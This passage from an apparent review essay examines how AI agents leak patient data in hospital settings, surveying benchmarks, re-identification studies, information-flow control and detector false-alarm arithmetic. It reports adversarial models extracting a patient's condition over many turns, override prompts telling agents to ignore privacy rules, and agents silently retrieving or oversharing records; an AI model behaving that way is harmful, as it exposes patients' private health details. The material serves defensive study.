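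These rates probably overstate how often a hospital would break the law. Guan and colleagues describe contextual leakage as a breach of HIPAA's minimum necessary standard, but that standard does not apply to disclosures to the patient, and the example answers address the patient. The fact that someone lives in a car is sensitive but would rarely identify them by itself. The questions also encouraged leakage, because using the private facts made for a better answer. The benchmark is stronger evidence that models carry sensitive details into new text than that outsiders could identify the patients.

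The method of judging leaks also adds uncertainty. Guan and colleagues trained a small language model to classify whether each answer implied each added fact, and compared its classifications with those of human evaluators on 350 answers from seven models. The judge flagged 90.7% of the leaking answers, but it flagged 63.7% of all answers, against 47.3% for the humans. Those figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 40% of the harmless answers.

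The errors also affected some models more than others. In this sample, the judge flagged leaks in 80% of Qwen's answers and 28% of GPT-5-nano's, but the humans found leaks in 41% of each model's answers. GPT-5-nano wrote the longest answers, averaging 652 words, and the judge had to process them in pieces. The table is not a sound basis for a hospital to choose between these two models.

Stronger protection reduced usefulness more. Guan and colleagues tried adding randomness to Med42-v2-8B's choice of words, a technique called local differential privacy. The share of leaking answers fell from 85.5% to 31.3%, but usefulness fell from 3.87 to 3.03. Further training on the benchmark's own examples worked better overall, cutting leaks only to 50.5% but raising usefulness to 4.25. The test questions came from the same benchmark, so the gain might be smaller on a hospital's real questions.

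The easiest measure to apply was a word limit. When GPT-5-nano had both the privacy instruction and a limit of 100 words, its leak rate fell from 54.6% to 14.8%, while its usefulness fell from 4.88 to 4.53. Giving the model three passages of the record instead of one raised leakage only moderately. These results suggest that, at least for this kind of leak, the length of an agent's output matters more than how much it reads. A hospital could set a similar limit on the free-text box in an insurance request.

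### Inferring a condition from conversation

A recipient may also work out a fact that the agent never stated. In *Disclosure Audits for LLM Agents*, Das, Sandler and Fioretto (2025) tested this with a simulated insurance claim. One model acted as the hospital's agent and had an invented patient's record, with each fact marked as appropriate or inappropriate to share. Another model played an insurance employee who was secretly trying to learn the patient's mental health condition. It used each reply to plan its next question, for up to 100 turns.

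After each turn, the adversary could guess the condition 20 times from varied versions of the conversation. An inference counted as a leak if at least 90% of the guesses were correct. By that measure, an adversary that planned several steps ahead succeeded with 14 of 20 patients (70%), and one that planned only its next question succeeded with 12 (60%). In one case the agent mentioned a prescription for sertraline, an antidepressant, and the adversary correctly inferred depression.

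A data loss prevention (DLP) rule could flag the word "sertraline". But insurers routinely receive lists of medicines, so the rule would also flag many legitimate claims.

The success rates need careful interpretation. The auditing software knew the true condition, which a real attacker would not. The adversary also guessed a mental health condition for every patient who had none, so a confident guess did not prove that a patient had one. The sample was small, and the main tests used Qwen 2.5 32B, which is now an old model. Newer agents may protect the facts better, but newer adversaries may also be better at guessing them. In a related test on family medical history, a larger adversary model got the agent to disclose the history outright in 90% of cases, compared with 55% for a small one.

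An unusually long conversation may be a practical warning sign. In the audit, conversations with an honest insurance employee finished within two to five turns and leaked nothing, whereas most of the successful attacks took ten to twenty. A hospital could have someone review any claim conversation that runs much longer than usual, regardless of its wording.

### Identifying patients from what remains

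Contextual leakage matters most when someone can tell whose details have leaked. In *Paradox of De-identification*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether patients could be identified from de-identified notes, using 222,949 notes from 170,283 patients at NYU Langone, a large New York hospital. They removed the identifiers with an existing tool, then trained a small language model to predict six facts from the remaining text: the patient's sex, neighbourhood, insurance type and area income, and the year and month of the note. They then searched the hospital's database for patients who matched the predictions and picked one at random.

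At best, this method identified the right patient 0.34% of the time, compared with 0.0091% for guessing the most common value for each fact. The researchers assumed that the attacker had the complete patient database, which few outsiders would have. But their attacker picked randomly among the matches, while a real one might use social media to narrow them down.

Jiang and colleagues also tested how much the medical content alone reveals. They measured this by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random true case above a random false one, where guessing gives 50%. A model given only the diagnosis predicted the patient's neighbourhood with an AUC of 58.6%. The AUC was 78.4% with the whole de-identified note and 82.8% with the identifiers left in. Removing the identifiers took away only a small part of the information about where patients lived.

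An average of 0.34% is a poor guide to a patient like Maria, because most patients at a large city hospital have far more common diagnoses.

The risk was far higher in a test of a clinical agent's outgoing messages. In *PrivMeSA*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replayed real emergency department visits with a small model running inside the hospital and three specialist models outside it. The hospital model could ask the specialists for advice, under instructions to withhold registration details and to give age ranges and descriptions of vital signs instead of exact figures. Before answering, the specialists could ask for one more fact, such as the patient's employer or household.

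Another model then extracted details such as age, sex and symptoms from the outgoing messages. Wang and colleagues counted how many of the 205,504 patients in the full dataset matched those details, and treated a patient as re-identifiable if ten or fewer did. They also compared the instructions with two other protections: an existing method that rewrites each message before sending it, and training the agent with rewards for accuracy and privacy.

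| Inside model and protection | Visits narrowed to ten or fewer patients | Patients narrowed to ten or fewer after linking their visits | Average accuracy on three clinical tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B, instructions only | 48% | 92% | 56.4% |
| Gemma 4 12B, rewriting | 1% | 8% | 52.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B, privacy training | 0% | 0% | 59.2% |
| Granite 4.2 8B, instructions only | 74% | 99% | 42.5% |
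| Granite 4.2 8B, rewriting | 42% | 91% | 42.0% |
| Granite 4.2 8B, privacy training | 0% | 0% | 58.3% |

For one visit by an 81-year-old woman with breathing trouble, the agent that was given only instructions revealed enough detail to narrow the matches to two patients. The trained agent called her an older adult and declined to give her occupation, which left 22,799 matching patients.

The linked figures show a weakness in DLP software that checks each message separately. A message with an age range and a symptom looks harmless, and so does the next one, but together they may fit only one person. To detect this, the hospital would have to record what each recipient has received about each patient, and that record would itself be sensitive.

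The test assumed a well-informed attacker who had the details of everyone in the dataset and knew which visits belonged to the same patient. A large insurer might have nearly that much information, but a stranger would not. Each patient also had at least three emergency visits, which made linking easier. Training worked much less well when the specialists in it never asked for personal information. An agent trained this way disclosed a personal detail in 81% of test cases once the specialists started asking.

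The evidence on research data is more reassuring. Ford, Pillinger and colleagues (2025) concluded in *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* that the re-identification risk is very low when de-identified notes stay in a secure data environment, where approved researchers work under supervision and can't bring in other datasets. They cite an earlier review that found only six published re-identification attacks on health data, none on clinical text. Only one targeted data that met a recognised de-identification standard, and it identified about 0.013% of people.

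Ford and colleagues reach their estimate by multiplying three probabilities: that the software misses an identifier, that an attacker recognises it, and that the attacker can access the text. The last probability is close to zero in a secure environment but close to one for an email that an agent has already sent to the wrong address, so their conclusion does not cover such emails. They also warn that unusual facts, such as the date someone left prison, are more common in free text than in database fields, and that having several records on one patient raises the risk.

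### Language models as judges of leaks

A language model can use details that other detectors don't, such as the shortened identifiers that Presidio almost always missed in the REDACT benchmark. Deciding whether a message is a leak is harder than picking up these details.

Researchers already use language models to judge leaks in their experiments, and they check samples of these judgments against human decisions. Agreement is high when the rules are explicit. *AgentCIScope* (2026), which gives its judge a written list of protected details, reports 92.0% agreement with humans on whether an agent had leaked anything in each of 50 tasks. With so few tasks, the true figure could be from about 81% to 97%. The judge in *CI-Work* (2026), a test of agents in office settings, matched the majority view of three people in 88% of cases. It rarely raised false alarms but missed some subtle leaks, so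 the benchmark's published leak rates are probably too low. The errors made by Guan and colleagues' judge were mostly false alarms.

People don't always agree on what a leak is. In *Privacy Disclosure Control Benchmark (PDC-Bench)* (2026), eight people labelled the same ten texts using a written guideline. Pairs of them agreed only 57% to 66% of the time, depending on the criterion. The model judges agreed with human labels on 82% to 87% of a separate set of 400 texts, but only one person labelled each text, so a second person might have disagreed with both that person and the model.

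Examples of human assessments can make the judges more consistent. According to *PrivacyAlign* (2026), leading models disagreed substantially with one another when they judged agents' responses unaided. Every pair of judges agreed more often after seeing how people had assessed other responses to the same scenario. A hospital could have its privacy officer rule on a few dozen real messages for each common task, such as scan requests, and include those rulings in the detector's instructions.

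These results still overstate how well a live detector would work. The judges in *AgentCIScope* and *MedPriv-Bench* knew which facts were protected and only had to decide whether the text revealed them. A detector checking Maria's summary would first have to work out that the scheduling service should not be told about her brother's gene. The hospital could supply a list of permitted details for each task, which would bring its detector closer to the test conditions. Without one, a language model still catches some of the leaks that would otherwise be missed because of summarising, but these results don't show that it would be right nine times out of ten.

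### Encoded data

None of the four methods works until the scanner can read the text. Email programs encode attachments for sending, zip files are compressed, and a faxed letter is an image, so the scanner must first decode the attachment, unpack the file or recognise the letters in the image. If it can't open a file, it should report the file as unchecked, not as clean. Hospitals can easily test this by sending themselves the same made-up record in each file type they use.

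Checking the output may not be enough when an attacker has made a model disguise data. *MIRAGE* (Revankar, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) found that a detector that read only the output and scored how unusual the text looked did little better than chance, with an AUC of 0.518. A detector that read the model's internal activity scored 0.918, but hospitals that use a model over the internet normally cannot access that activity.

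### Labelling data at its source

The main alternative to checking what the text looks like is information-flow control. The hospital labels each document with the people and systems that may receive it, and software applies that label to everything an agent writes after reading the document.

Suppose the hospital lets Maria's cardiology note go to the cardiology team, the billing office and her insurer, but restricts her genetic report to the cardiology team. The software keeps a running label for the agent, which changes as the agent reads:

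| What the agent has read | Who may receive what it writes |
|---|---|
| The hospital's public opening hours | Anyone |
| The opening hours and the cardiology note | Cardiology team, billing office, insurer |
| All of that and the genetic report | Cardiology team |

Each new document can only shorten the list, because a recipient has to be allowed to see everything the agent has read. If the agent now tries to email the insurer, the software blocks the message because the insurer is not on the list. The software never examines the wording, so it blocks the message whether the agent copied the report, summarised it or translated it into Spanish. The same rule would have stopped the two-sentence summary from reaching the scheduling service.

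Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe this way of combining lists of readers in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. Their system, Microsoft's FIDES, also labels data as trustworthy or not, so that an instruction hidden in a referral letter cannot trigger an email. CaMeL (2025), an earlier system with a related design, separates the agent's plan from the data the agent handles and restricts how outside data can influence the agent's actions, as the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) explains.

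The rule that makes this method work can also block harmless messages. A language model mixes everything it reads, and nobody can yet trace which part of its output came from which document. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) therefore concludes that the output must keep the labels of everything the model has read. After reading Maria's genetic report, the agent could not even tell the insurer "The scan is on Tuesday", although that sentence reveals nothing about her genes. As the agent keeps reading, the list of permitted recipients may shrink to almost nobody, a problem known as label creep. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent security, warns that label creep can make agents unusable unless there are safe, automatic rules for releasing data.

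FIDES reduces the problem by keeping restricted documents out of the agent's view. It can store the genetic report under a placeholder name, which shows the agent that the report exists without revealing its contents. If the agent needs a fact from the report, a second model with no access to tools reads it and returns an answer in a fixed format. For Maria's scan, this could be a yes or no to "Does the report support the request?" The hospital could allow that answer to go to the insurer while still withholding the report.

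Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday agent tasks combined with prompt injection attacks. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack. With the policy checks on, it completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with the reasoning model o1. With the checks off, the extra machinery made FIDES do 6.3% worse than the basic agent. The tasks were not medical, and the models are now old.

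Later systems show similar results. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) presents FlowSeal, which labels records by their owner and checks every attempt to write or share something. Across several benchmarks, it let through at most 3.3% of the protected items. It scored 72.4% for usefulness on harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best other defence. FlowSeal avoids some needless blocking by using a separate language model to check whether the proposed text reveals a protected record. This makes it more practical, but whether a summary is released then depends on a model that can make mistakes.

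The loss of completed tasks is clearer in tests where no person was available to approve exceptions. *Flowsh* (2026), a system that controls which commands an agent can run, failed to complete 21 test runs of knowledge tasks. In 18 of them, it had blocked a network request on confidentiality grounds or a tool call that needed approval. When a person is available, though, they need not be interrupted constantly. In 39 of 45 runs where an attack reached the model, the first request for approval concerned the attack rather than the harmless steps before it.

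A hospital can limit label creep through the way it arranges its agents. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated more than 9,000 tasks without real language models. Restrictions spread less when agents could contact each other directly, because no coordinating agent picked up every label. They also spread less when only a few agents had the sensitive tools. Using more agents helped too, but could greatly increase the number of connections to monitor. None of these arrangements prevented label creep, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that such systems need a way to remove labels safely.

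For Maria's hospital, this would mean letting only one agent open genetic reports and having a different agent deal with insurers. When the second agent needs something from a report, a staff member could approve its release. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a strict form of approval that is valid once, for one recipient and one exact text. If the agent changed the summary after the billing clerk approved it, the agent would need a new approval. The system cannot control what the insurer does with the text afterwards.

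Labels also don't stop an agent from sending too much data to a permitted recipient. If the hospital allows the insurer to receive all of Maria's cardiology notes, an agent can send ten years of them in support of one scan, and the check will pass. Preventing that requires a label for each task, or a detector that compares the message with what the insurer asked for. Labels also don't help when a worker pastes notes into an unapproved tool, because that tool doesn't read the labels.

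## Experiments that record what agents read and pass on

Several research groups have given agents the records of invented patients and logged what the agents do. These experiments measure how often agents put patient data in messages and how often they open records they don't need. Tests on labelled or rewritten text measure only whether a detector would recognise patient data in a message.

### How the experiments work

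In these experiments, researchers write a record for an invented patient and decide which details a task needs. Some also plant canaries, unique made-up values that they can search for afterwards. If Maria Okafor is a test patient and only her record contains the number 4071826, any message with that number must have drawn on her record.

The agent then does an ordinary task while software logs its tool calls, its messages to other agents and its final answer. The researchers compare what the agent retrieved and passed on with what the task needed. In Maria's case, the log might show that the agent opened her genetic report, which the insurer had not asked for. The agent would then have retrieved too much, even if the form it sent was correct. If it also mentioned the report to the agent that drafts the summary, it would have passed on too much.

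A search for canaries finds only exact copies, so some experiments also use a language model to check whether a message reveals a protected fact in different words.

### Leaks between agents

El Yagoubi and colleagues wrote 1,000 scenarios for their benchmark, 250 of them about healthcare jobs such as scheduling, insurance claims and handling laboratory results. The median scenario had 29 protected fields, and the task needed three of them. Two specialists in each area independently decided which fields to permit.

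Five models ran each scenario twice, once as a single agent and once as a pair in which one agent delegated work to the other. This produced 4,979 usable traces, each covering both versions. The table shows how often the paired agents leaked at least one field.

| Where the leak appeared | All scenarios | Healthcare |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 27.2% | 24.7% |
| Messages between agents | 68.8% | 87.1% |
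| Any measured channel | 68.9% | 87.1% |
| Other channels only, with a clean final answer | 41.7% | 62.4% |

Shared memory, the third measured channel, leaked data in 46.7% of all traces, but every one of those traces also had a leak in at least one of the other two channels. Single agents leaked data in 43.2% of their final answers, so splitting the work among several agents reduced leaks in final answers but added new channels through which data could leak.

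Checking only the final answer would have missed about 61% of the leaking traces in El Yagoubi and colleagues' experiment, and about 72% of those in healthcare. They write that checks of the output alone miss "41.7% of violations", but that figure is too low because it is the difference in percentage points between the 68.9% of all traces that leaked anywhere and the 27.2% that leaked in the answer.

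The models, all from 2024, leaked at widely different rates. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked in 3.3% of its final answers and 28.1% of its messages to other agents, while the figures for Mistral Large were 47.5% and 96.2%.

Half the scenarios included an attack, but the attacks made little difference. Messages between agents leaked in 69.3% of the traces without an attack and in 66.3% of those with the strongest kind. In a smaller test of four popular agent frameworks, also without attacks, only 28% to 35% of runs leaked in this way. El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute the difference between the two experiments to the attacks in the main one, but that cannot be the reason, because its traces leaked about as often without attacks. Different scenarios or settings probably explain the difference, and a hospital should not assume that either experiment's rate would apply to its own agents.

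One experiment measured leaks through tool inputs and logs separately, using 100 scenarios per model. Agents sent unneeded data to outside tools in 62% to 86% of scenarios, depending on the model. Such data appeared in the logs even more often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, sent it to tools in 74% of scenarios but left it in the logs in 85%, because the logs also included its reasoning.

Agents are particularly prone to sharing unnecessary details in text boxes on forms and tickets. *ToolPrivacyBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents on multi-step business tasks, including healthcare ones, with no attacker involved. It specified which details each tool needed, since a symptom may belong in the clinical record but not in a payment request. On the invented workflows, the agents scored 92 to 98 out of 100 for completing the task. But of the private details that support tickets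 did not need, the agents included 51%, and of those that handoffs to another team did not need, they included 35%.

The placement of a hospital's detector can therefore matter more than its quality. In a set of scenarios that El Yagoubi and colleagues designed to test defences, a filter on final answers cut leaks in those answers from 48% to 1%, but leaks through internal channels stayed at 31% because the filter did not check them. In another test, a prototype that also removed unneeded fields from messages and memory cut internal leaks from 31.5% to 2.4%, while the share of tasks completed fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. Agents banned from sharing any sensitive data completed only 35% to 65% of tasks.

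### What each detector caught

El Yagoubi and colleagues looked for leaks in three stages. They searched for canaries, then for structured identifiers such as social security numbers and diagnosis codes, and finally had a small language model judge whether the text gave away a protected fact. They tested the stages on 1,000 labelled passages:

| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
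| Canary search | 8.0% | 0% |
| Canary search and patterns | 18.0% | 0.2% |
| All three stages | 93.4% | 4.8% |

A breakdown of leaks found in the agents' runs has similar proportions. The canary search found 18, the patterns another 24, and the language model another 184, or about 82% of the total. In the leaks that only the language model found, agents had typically reworded the data, such as by writing that a patient "is being treated for diabetes" instead of giving the diagnosis code. The total of 226 leaks is hard to reconcile with the roughly 3,400 traces that leaked, so the proportions are only a rough guide.

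The benchmark's design also affects these results. Its protected data came in three forms: canaries, realistic numbers, and facts stated in ordinary sentences. The first two detectors could not have recognised the third form. The result is still a warning for hospitals that rely on pattern matching, because agents do pass on facts in sentences. The experiment did not include exact data matching, so it provides little evidence about that method.

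A specialist reviewed 100 of the detected leaks and confirmed 94. El Yagoubi and colleagues describe their leak rates as lower bounds because the language model misses some leaks, but the false alarms raise the measured rates.

### Retrieving identifiers without revealing them

An agent can also retrieve a patient's identifiers and never mention them. Lee, Banerjee and Lee measured this "silent access" in 374,000 trials (*Accessed, never disclosed*, 2026). They invented 100 patients and gave five models three tools. Two tools returned clinical information and laboratory results without identifiers. The third returned names, birth dates, record numbers and other identifiers, all canaries.

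Four of the nine clinical tasks, such as looking up a record number, needed identifiers, while the other five, such as checking for drug interactions, did not. In each trial, the model first chose which tools to use, then wrote its answer from what they had returned.

Lee and colleagues varied two parts of the instructions, the hospital's policy and the user's request. The policy ranged from an order to gather everything to a formal policy that restricted the identifier tool. Between these extremes, there was either no policy or a request to access identifiers only when strictly necessary. The user's request was either plain or included pressure, such as a claim to be a senior auditor or a false statement that every tool call had been approved.

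The table covers the tasks that needed no identifiers. The first two columns of figures combine all the policies except the order to gather everything.

| Model | Trials with an unneeded retrieval | Trials with silent access | Silent access under the strictest policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.4% | 10.4% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 18.8% | 9.8% | 6.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 10.5% | 5.5% | 1.1% |
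| GPT-5.5 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Claude Opus 4.8 never retrieved identifiers it did not need, even when told to gather everything. GPT-5.5 retrieved unneeded identifiers in 20.9% of trials when told to gather everything, in 0.5% when given no policy, and in none under the two policies that restricted access.

For the other three models, Lee and colleagues found that 48% to 93% of the unneeded retrievals under the strictest policy left no canary in the answer. These percentages are based on few events, because the models made unneeded retrievals in only 1.3% to 6.7% of trials under that policy. All the unneeded retrievals that left no canary followed a prompt in which the user tried to override the rules, for instance by telling the agent to ignore privacy constraints. Plain requests led to no such retrievals under either restrictive policy.

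Lee and colleagues had a language model score the answers on a four-point scale. Answers written after an unneeded retrieval scored no better overall, although a small benefit remains possible. Restricting access also had a drawback. Under the milder restrictive policy, Claude Opus 4.8 failed to make 15.4% of the retrievals its tasks required.

The identifier tool's description always included a warning that the tool was restricted and a list of the purposes that justified using it, even in the trials with no policy. A hospital's agents may not have such a warning, and might retrieve more without it.

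Data loss prevention (DLP) software that inspects outgoing messages cannot detect silent access, because the messages don't contain the patient data. The hospital needs a log that records both the agent's tool calls and its task. A reviewer can then see that an agent checking a drug interaction did not need Maria's details.

Lee and colleagues searched for exact values and fixed parts of them, so an answer that turned a birth date into an age would count as silent. They therefore treat their silent access rates as upper limits.

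### Checking each tool call before it runs

Lee and colleagues also tested a check that approves or refuses each call to the identifier tool before the tool returns any data. They collected 5,188 calls that DeepSeek V4 Pro had proposed under the strictest policy, of which 1,356 were unneeded and 3,832 were needed. Three different checkers then judged the same calls:

| Checker | Unneeded calls wrongly approved | Needed calls wrongly refused |
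|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, judging its own calls | 0.885% | 1.253% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0.574% |
| Fixed rule based on the type of task | 0% | 0% |

The fixed rule was bound to score perfectly because it used the researchers' own labels. The two models had a similar advantage because their instructions stated which purposes justify retrieving identifiers, the same criterion the researchers had used to label the tasks. Lee and colleagues caution that the results are an upper bound on how well such a check would work and do not carry over to a setting where nobody has specified the criterion in advance.

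In a hospital, much of the work would be writing that criterion. Maria's insurer needs her name and plan number to process the request, but the radiology department doesn't need them to say which appointments are open. Someone would have to decide what information is needed for every task the agents do, and revise those decisions when an insurer changed its form.

If a hospital's agents made 10,000 necessary retrievals a day, a refusal rate of 0.574% would block about 57 of them. Lee and colleagues recommend letting staff override refusals and logging each override, because staff who can't override a refusal may look for ways around the check. They did not test what an agent does after a refusal, or whether instructions hidden in a document could mislead the checker.

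If the hospital knows the type of task in advance, it can skip the model and withhold the identifier tool from agents whose tasks don't need it. A model-based check is more useful when staff write requests in their own words and the software has to work out what they want.

### Taking more than the task needs

Agents may also take data other than identifiers that they don't need. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested agents for seven kinds of excess retrieval in 1,182 invented cases from healthcare and 15 other areas. No one attacked the agents or asked them to break a rule, and every task could be finished without the extra data.

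| What the agent takes | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An unrelated file with an ordinary name | 217 | A staff list containing a doctor's medical leave, opened while checking a patient's glucose |
| An unrelated file with a sensitive name | 158 | A file of passwords, opened during a similar check |
| The same document in another format | 145 | The spreadsheet behind a loan report |
| Records from outside the period | 138 | A full history of vital signs when the task concerns today's |
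| Extra fields | 218 | A whole patient record, including the home address, for two laboratory values |
| A file marked confidential | 163 | An assessment with psychiatric details about a patient's brother |
| Evidence for a sensitive conclusion | 143 | Purchases that suggest a customer is pregnant |

The ten models took more data than the task needed in 6.8% to 52.0% of cases. The lowest rate came from a small Llama model that completed only 54% of the tasks, and the highest from Claude Sonnet 4, which completed 86%. In general, models that completed more tasks also took unneeded data more often. GPT-5.1 was an exception. It completed 86% of the tasks but took unneeded data in 20.6% of cases.

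Claude's results here look very different from those in Lee and colleagues' experiment. Claude Sonnet 4 is an older model than Claude Opus 4.8, and the tests also differed. Lee and colleagues put all the identifiers behind one tool with a warning on it, while an agent in PrivacyPeek often had to decide for itself which files and fields mattered. Most hospital records are probably closer to the PrivacyPeek setup.

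Zhang and colleagues report how often each model retrieved too much data, but not how often this happened for each kind of data. Their only rates by kind come from a follow-up test. After the agent had finished, they switched off its tools and asked a question aimed at one sensitive fact. On average, the models disclosed the fact in 53.3% of the cases about sensitive conclusions, compared with 9.5% for the kind of data with the lowest rate. Some disclosures came from agents with no recorded excess retrieval, so the test measures what an agent will reveal when asked, not how often it retrieves too much of each kind of data.

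The agents' original answers usually gave no sign of the problem. Zhang and colleagues' breakdown of outcomes implies that when an agent had taken too much information, its answer left out the sensitive fact in 64% to 92% of cases, depending on the model. According to their summary, *AgentSCOPE* (2026), a benchmark that labels what is appropriate at each stage of 62 scenarios, also revealed far more violations than a check of the output did, mostly when a tool returned data.

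Telling agents to protect privacy helped only partly. An instruction listing protected categories, such as health records, reduced excess retrieval from 20.6% to 11.8% of cases for GPT-5.1 and from 48.2% to 36.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For all five models given this instruction, the rate stayed above half its original level.

Marking the data itself as confidential did not reliably help either. In the follow-up test, seven of the ten models disclosed more in the 44 cases where the sensitive text contained such a marker than in the other cases. The comparison is weak, because the marked cases were few and differed from the rest in other ways. Zhang and colleagues recommend limiting what the tools can return. A hospital could give an agent a query that returns only a patient's latest glucose result instead of the whole record.

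### Requests that would break the rules

In the experiments so far, the agent usually took or shared too much data while doing a legitimate job. Staff can also ask for something that would itself violate patients' privacy. Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025) wrote 81 such requests in *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*, based on common violations in healthcare such as sharing more than necessary, misdirecting emails, looking up a patient without a valid reason and posting patient details on social media.

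Fifteen models complied with the requests in 86.5% of cases on average. When the system instructions told them to follow HIPAA and the GDPR, they still complied with the requests in 66.8% of cases. The requests asked for text to copy and paste, with no commentary, which may have discouraged the models from objecting. Removing that instruction lowered the average only from 86.5% to 84.0%.

Pan and colleagues then tried four ways of disguising the requests. The most effective was adding a superficial reminder to keep the patient's information confidential. Similar reminders in a hospital's prompt templates may therefore not protect patients.

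These were chat models with no tools, so they could write text but not send it, and the newest dated from mid-2025. The 86.5% figure therefore does not predict how often an agent would leak data, but it suggests that a hospital should not rely on the model to refuse improper requests from staff and should have a control outside the model, such as a limit on who can receive data.

### Whether internal sharing is a leak

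The highest leak rates in these experiments depend on a disputed definition of a leak. If Maria's scheduling agent passes her chart to another agent on the hospital's servers that is also allowed to read it, nobody outside the hospital has learned anything. The hospital could reasonably say that no leak has occurred, and HIPAA's exclusions for good-faith mistakes by authorised staff might support that view.

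El Yagoubi and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark mainly measures violations of data minimisation rules, and they do not claim that every case of internal oversharing is a breach. They add that a hospital might accept such sharing if it fully trusts its agents and secures its logs.

The definition of a leak may be stricter still. In one place it allows each channel the fields that the task needs there, but in another it counts every protected field as unauthorised in internal channels. Under the second rule, a scheduling agent that passed on only the patient's name would count as leaking. The 87.1% rate for healthcare messages is therefore a poor estimate of how often patient data escapes from a hospital.

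The main counterargument is that internal messages rarely disappear once the task is done. The system may store them in logs or in the agent's memory, where other people and later tasks can access them. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) describes a gateway that writes every tool call to a file without removing secrets. If a user later asks the agent to read recent logs to troubleshoot a problem, the agent can repeat passwords from earlier calls. It could reveal patient data from a log in the same way, possibly to someone with no right to see it.

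Memory carries a similar risk. *Agentic AI in medicine* (2026), a review of the field, notes that an agent's memory may contain protected health information (PHI) and recommends that the memory have the same access controls as the clinical record. If the scheduling agent remembers Maria's genetic result, a clerk who cannot open her report might still learn it by asking the agent.

Some messages between agents also leave the hospital. In the system that Wang and colleagues tested, a reply that disclosed too much to one of the outside specialists went to another organisation. Data also leaves the hospital whenever an outside company runs the language model or keeps the logs. A contract may make that disclosure lawful, but the hospital no longer controls the data.

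*AgentCIScope* defines a leak more narrowly, counting only protected data that reaches an outside recipient who should not have it. It tests current models on 936 office tasks. Agents still leaked in 32.5% of the tasks with Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code, and in 94.4% with Gemini 3.8 Flash running in Google's framework. These rates are inflated because the instructions were written to tempt agents into oversharing and the researchers kept only the tasks on which another agent had already leaked. The tests therefore do not measure how often agents would leak on ordinary requests.

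The same benchmark suggests that DLP works best on the kinds of data that agents leak least. On average, the agents leaked 17.1% of the protected credit card details and 29.4% of the social security numbers, which pattern matching can often detect, but 84.7% of the personal preferences, which have no standard format. Violations of HIPAA's rules on health data were also less common than violations of broader privacy rules, so the averages across all tasks may overstate the risk to medical details.

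A hospital can settle most of the dispute for its own systems by tracing where the data sent through each channel ends up. If two agents exchange a chart on the hospital's servers and no copy remains, the hospital can record this as excess access and fix it when convenient. If the chart ends up in a log that a vendor or unauthorised staff can read, the hospital should investigate it as a possible breach.

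### What invented records cannot show about a hospital

Invented records are usually tidier than real ones. Lee and colleagues could have one tool return identifiers and the others return clinical facts, but they acknowledge that this separation fails for free-text notes. Maria's cardiologist may have written her name, her town and her brother's diagnosis in a paragraph about her heart. An agent that needs the paragraph must also read those details, and a check on tool calls could only allow or block the whole note.

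*CliniCARE-Bench* (2026) comes closer to hospital conditions. It uses real, de-identified records from the MIMIC collection and preserves their mixture of notes, orders and results. Its main clinical tools give the agent access to one patient at a time, and it logs every call for replay. It was designed to test medical reasoning, but an experiment on excess access could use the same design with canaries added to the notes.

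The experiments also depend on a judgment about what information each task needs, and clinicians might disagree with it. In PrivacyPeek, an agent asked for today's vital signs breaks the rules if it loads the full history, which reveals an earlier episode of dangerously low blood sugar. A doctor might well want to know about that episode. Zhang and colleagues exclude anything useful only as context, which makes scoring clear but may not suit medicine. Lee and colleagues based their labels on clinical guidelines, but no clinician reviewed the labels.

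Permissions in a real hospital could raise or lower the rates. The tools in Lee and colleagues' experiment answered every request, whereas a record system might refuse some. But many hospital tools return broad sections of a chart even when the agent asks for less, so it receives too much.

A single run without a leak is weak evidence that an agent is safe. When *AgentCIScope* ran each task five times instead of once, the share of tasks that leaked at least once with Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code rose from 32.5% to 46.0%. A hospital may run the same kind of task thousands of times a month, so it needs to repeat its tests, especially after changing the model or the software around it.

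A hospital could run similar experiments in a test copy of its record system. It would add invented patients, put canaries in both their notes and the database fields, and have a clinician and a privacy officer list the details permitted for each task before any agent starts. Comparing the logs with those lists would show what the hospital's agents take and where they send it.

The hospital could also keep a few invented patients in the live system. No real task concerns them, so an agent that opens one of their charts has almost certainly searched too widely, and nobody has to judge what the task needed. If the hospital added their details to the table for exact data matching, the DLP software could raise an alert when any of those details appeared in an outgoing message. This would detect an agent that searches through many patients' records, but not one that reads too much of Maria's chart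 while working on her scan.

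## False alarms: operator surveys and the arithmetic of rare leaks

If very few agent messages are leaks, even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms. Suppose a hospital's agents send a million messages (25,000 tasks at 40 messages each), and 100 of them are leaks. A detector with 95% recall finds 95 of the leaks. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless messages, so only about 9% of its alerts are correct. With a false-positive rate of 1%, it raises about 10,000 false alarms, and fewer than 1% of its alerts are correct.

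If *p* is the share of messages that are leaks, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, then:

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

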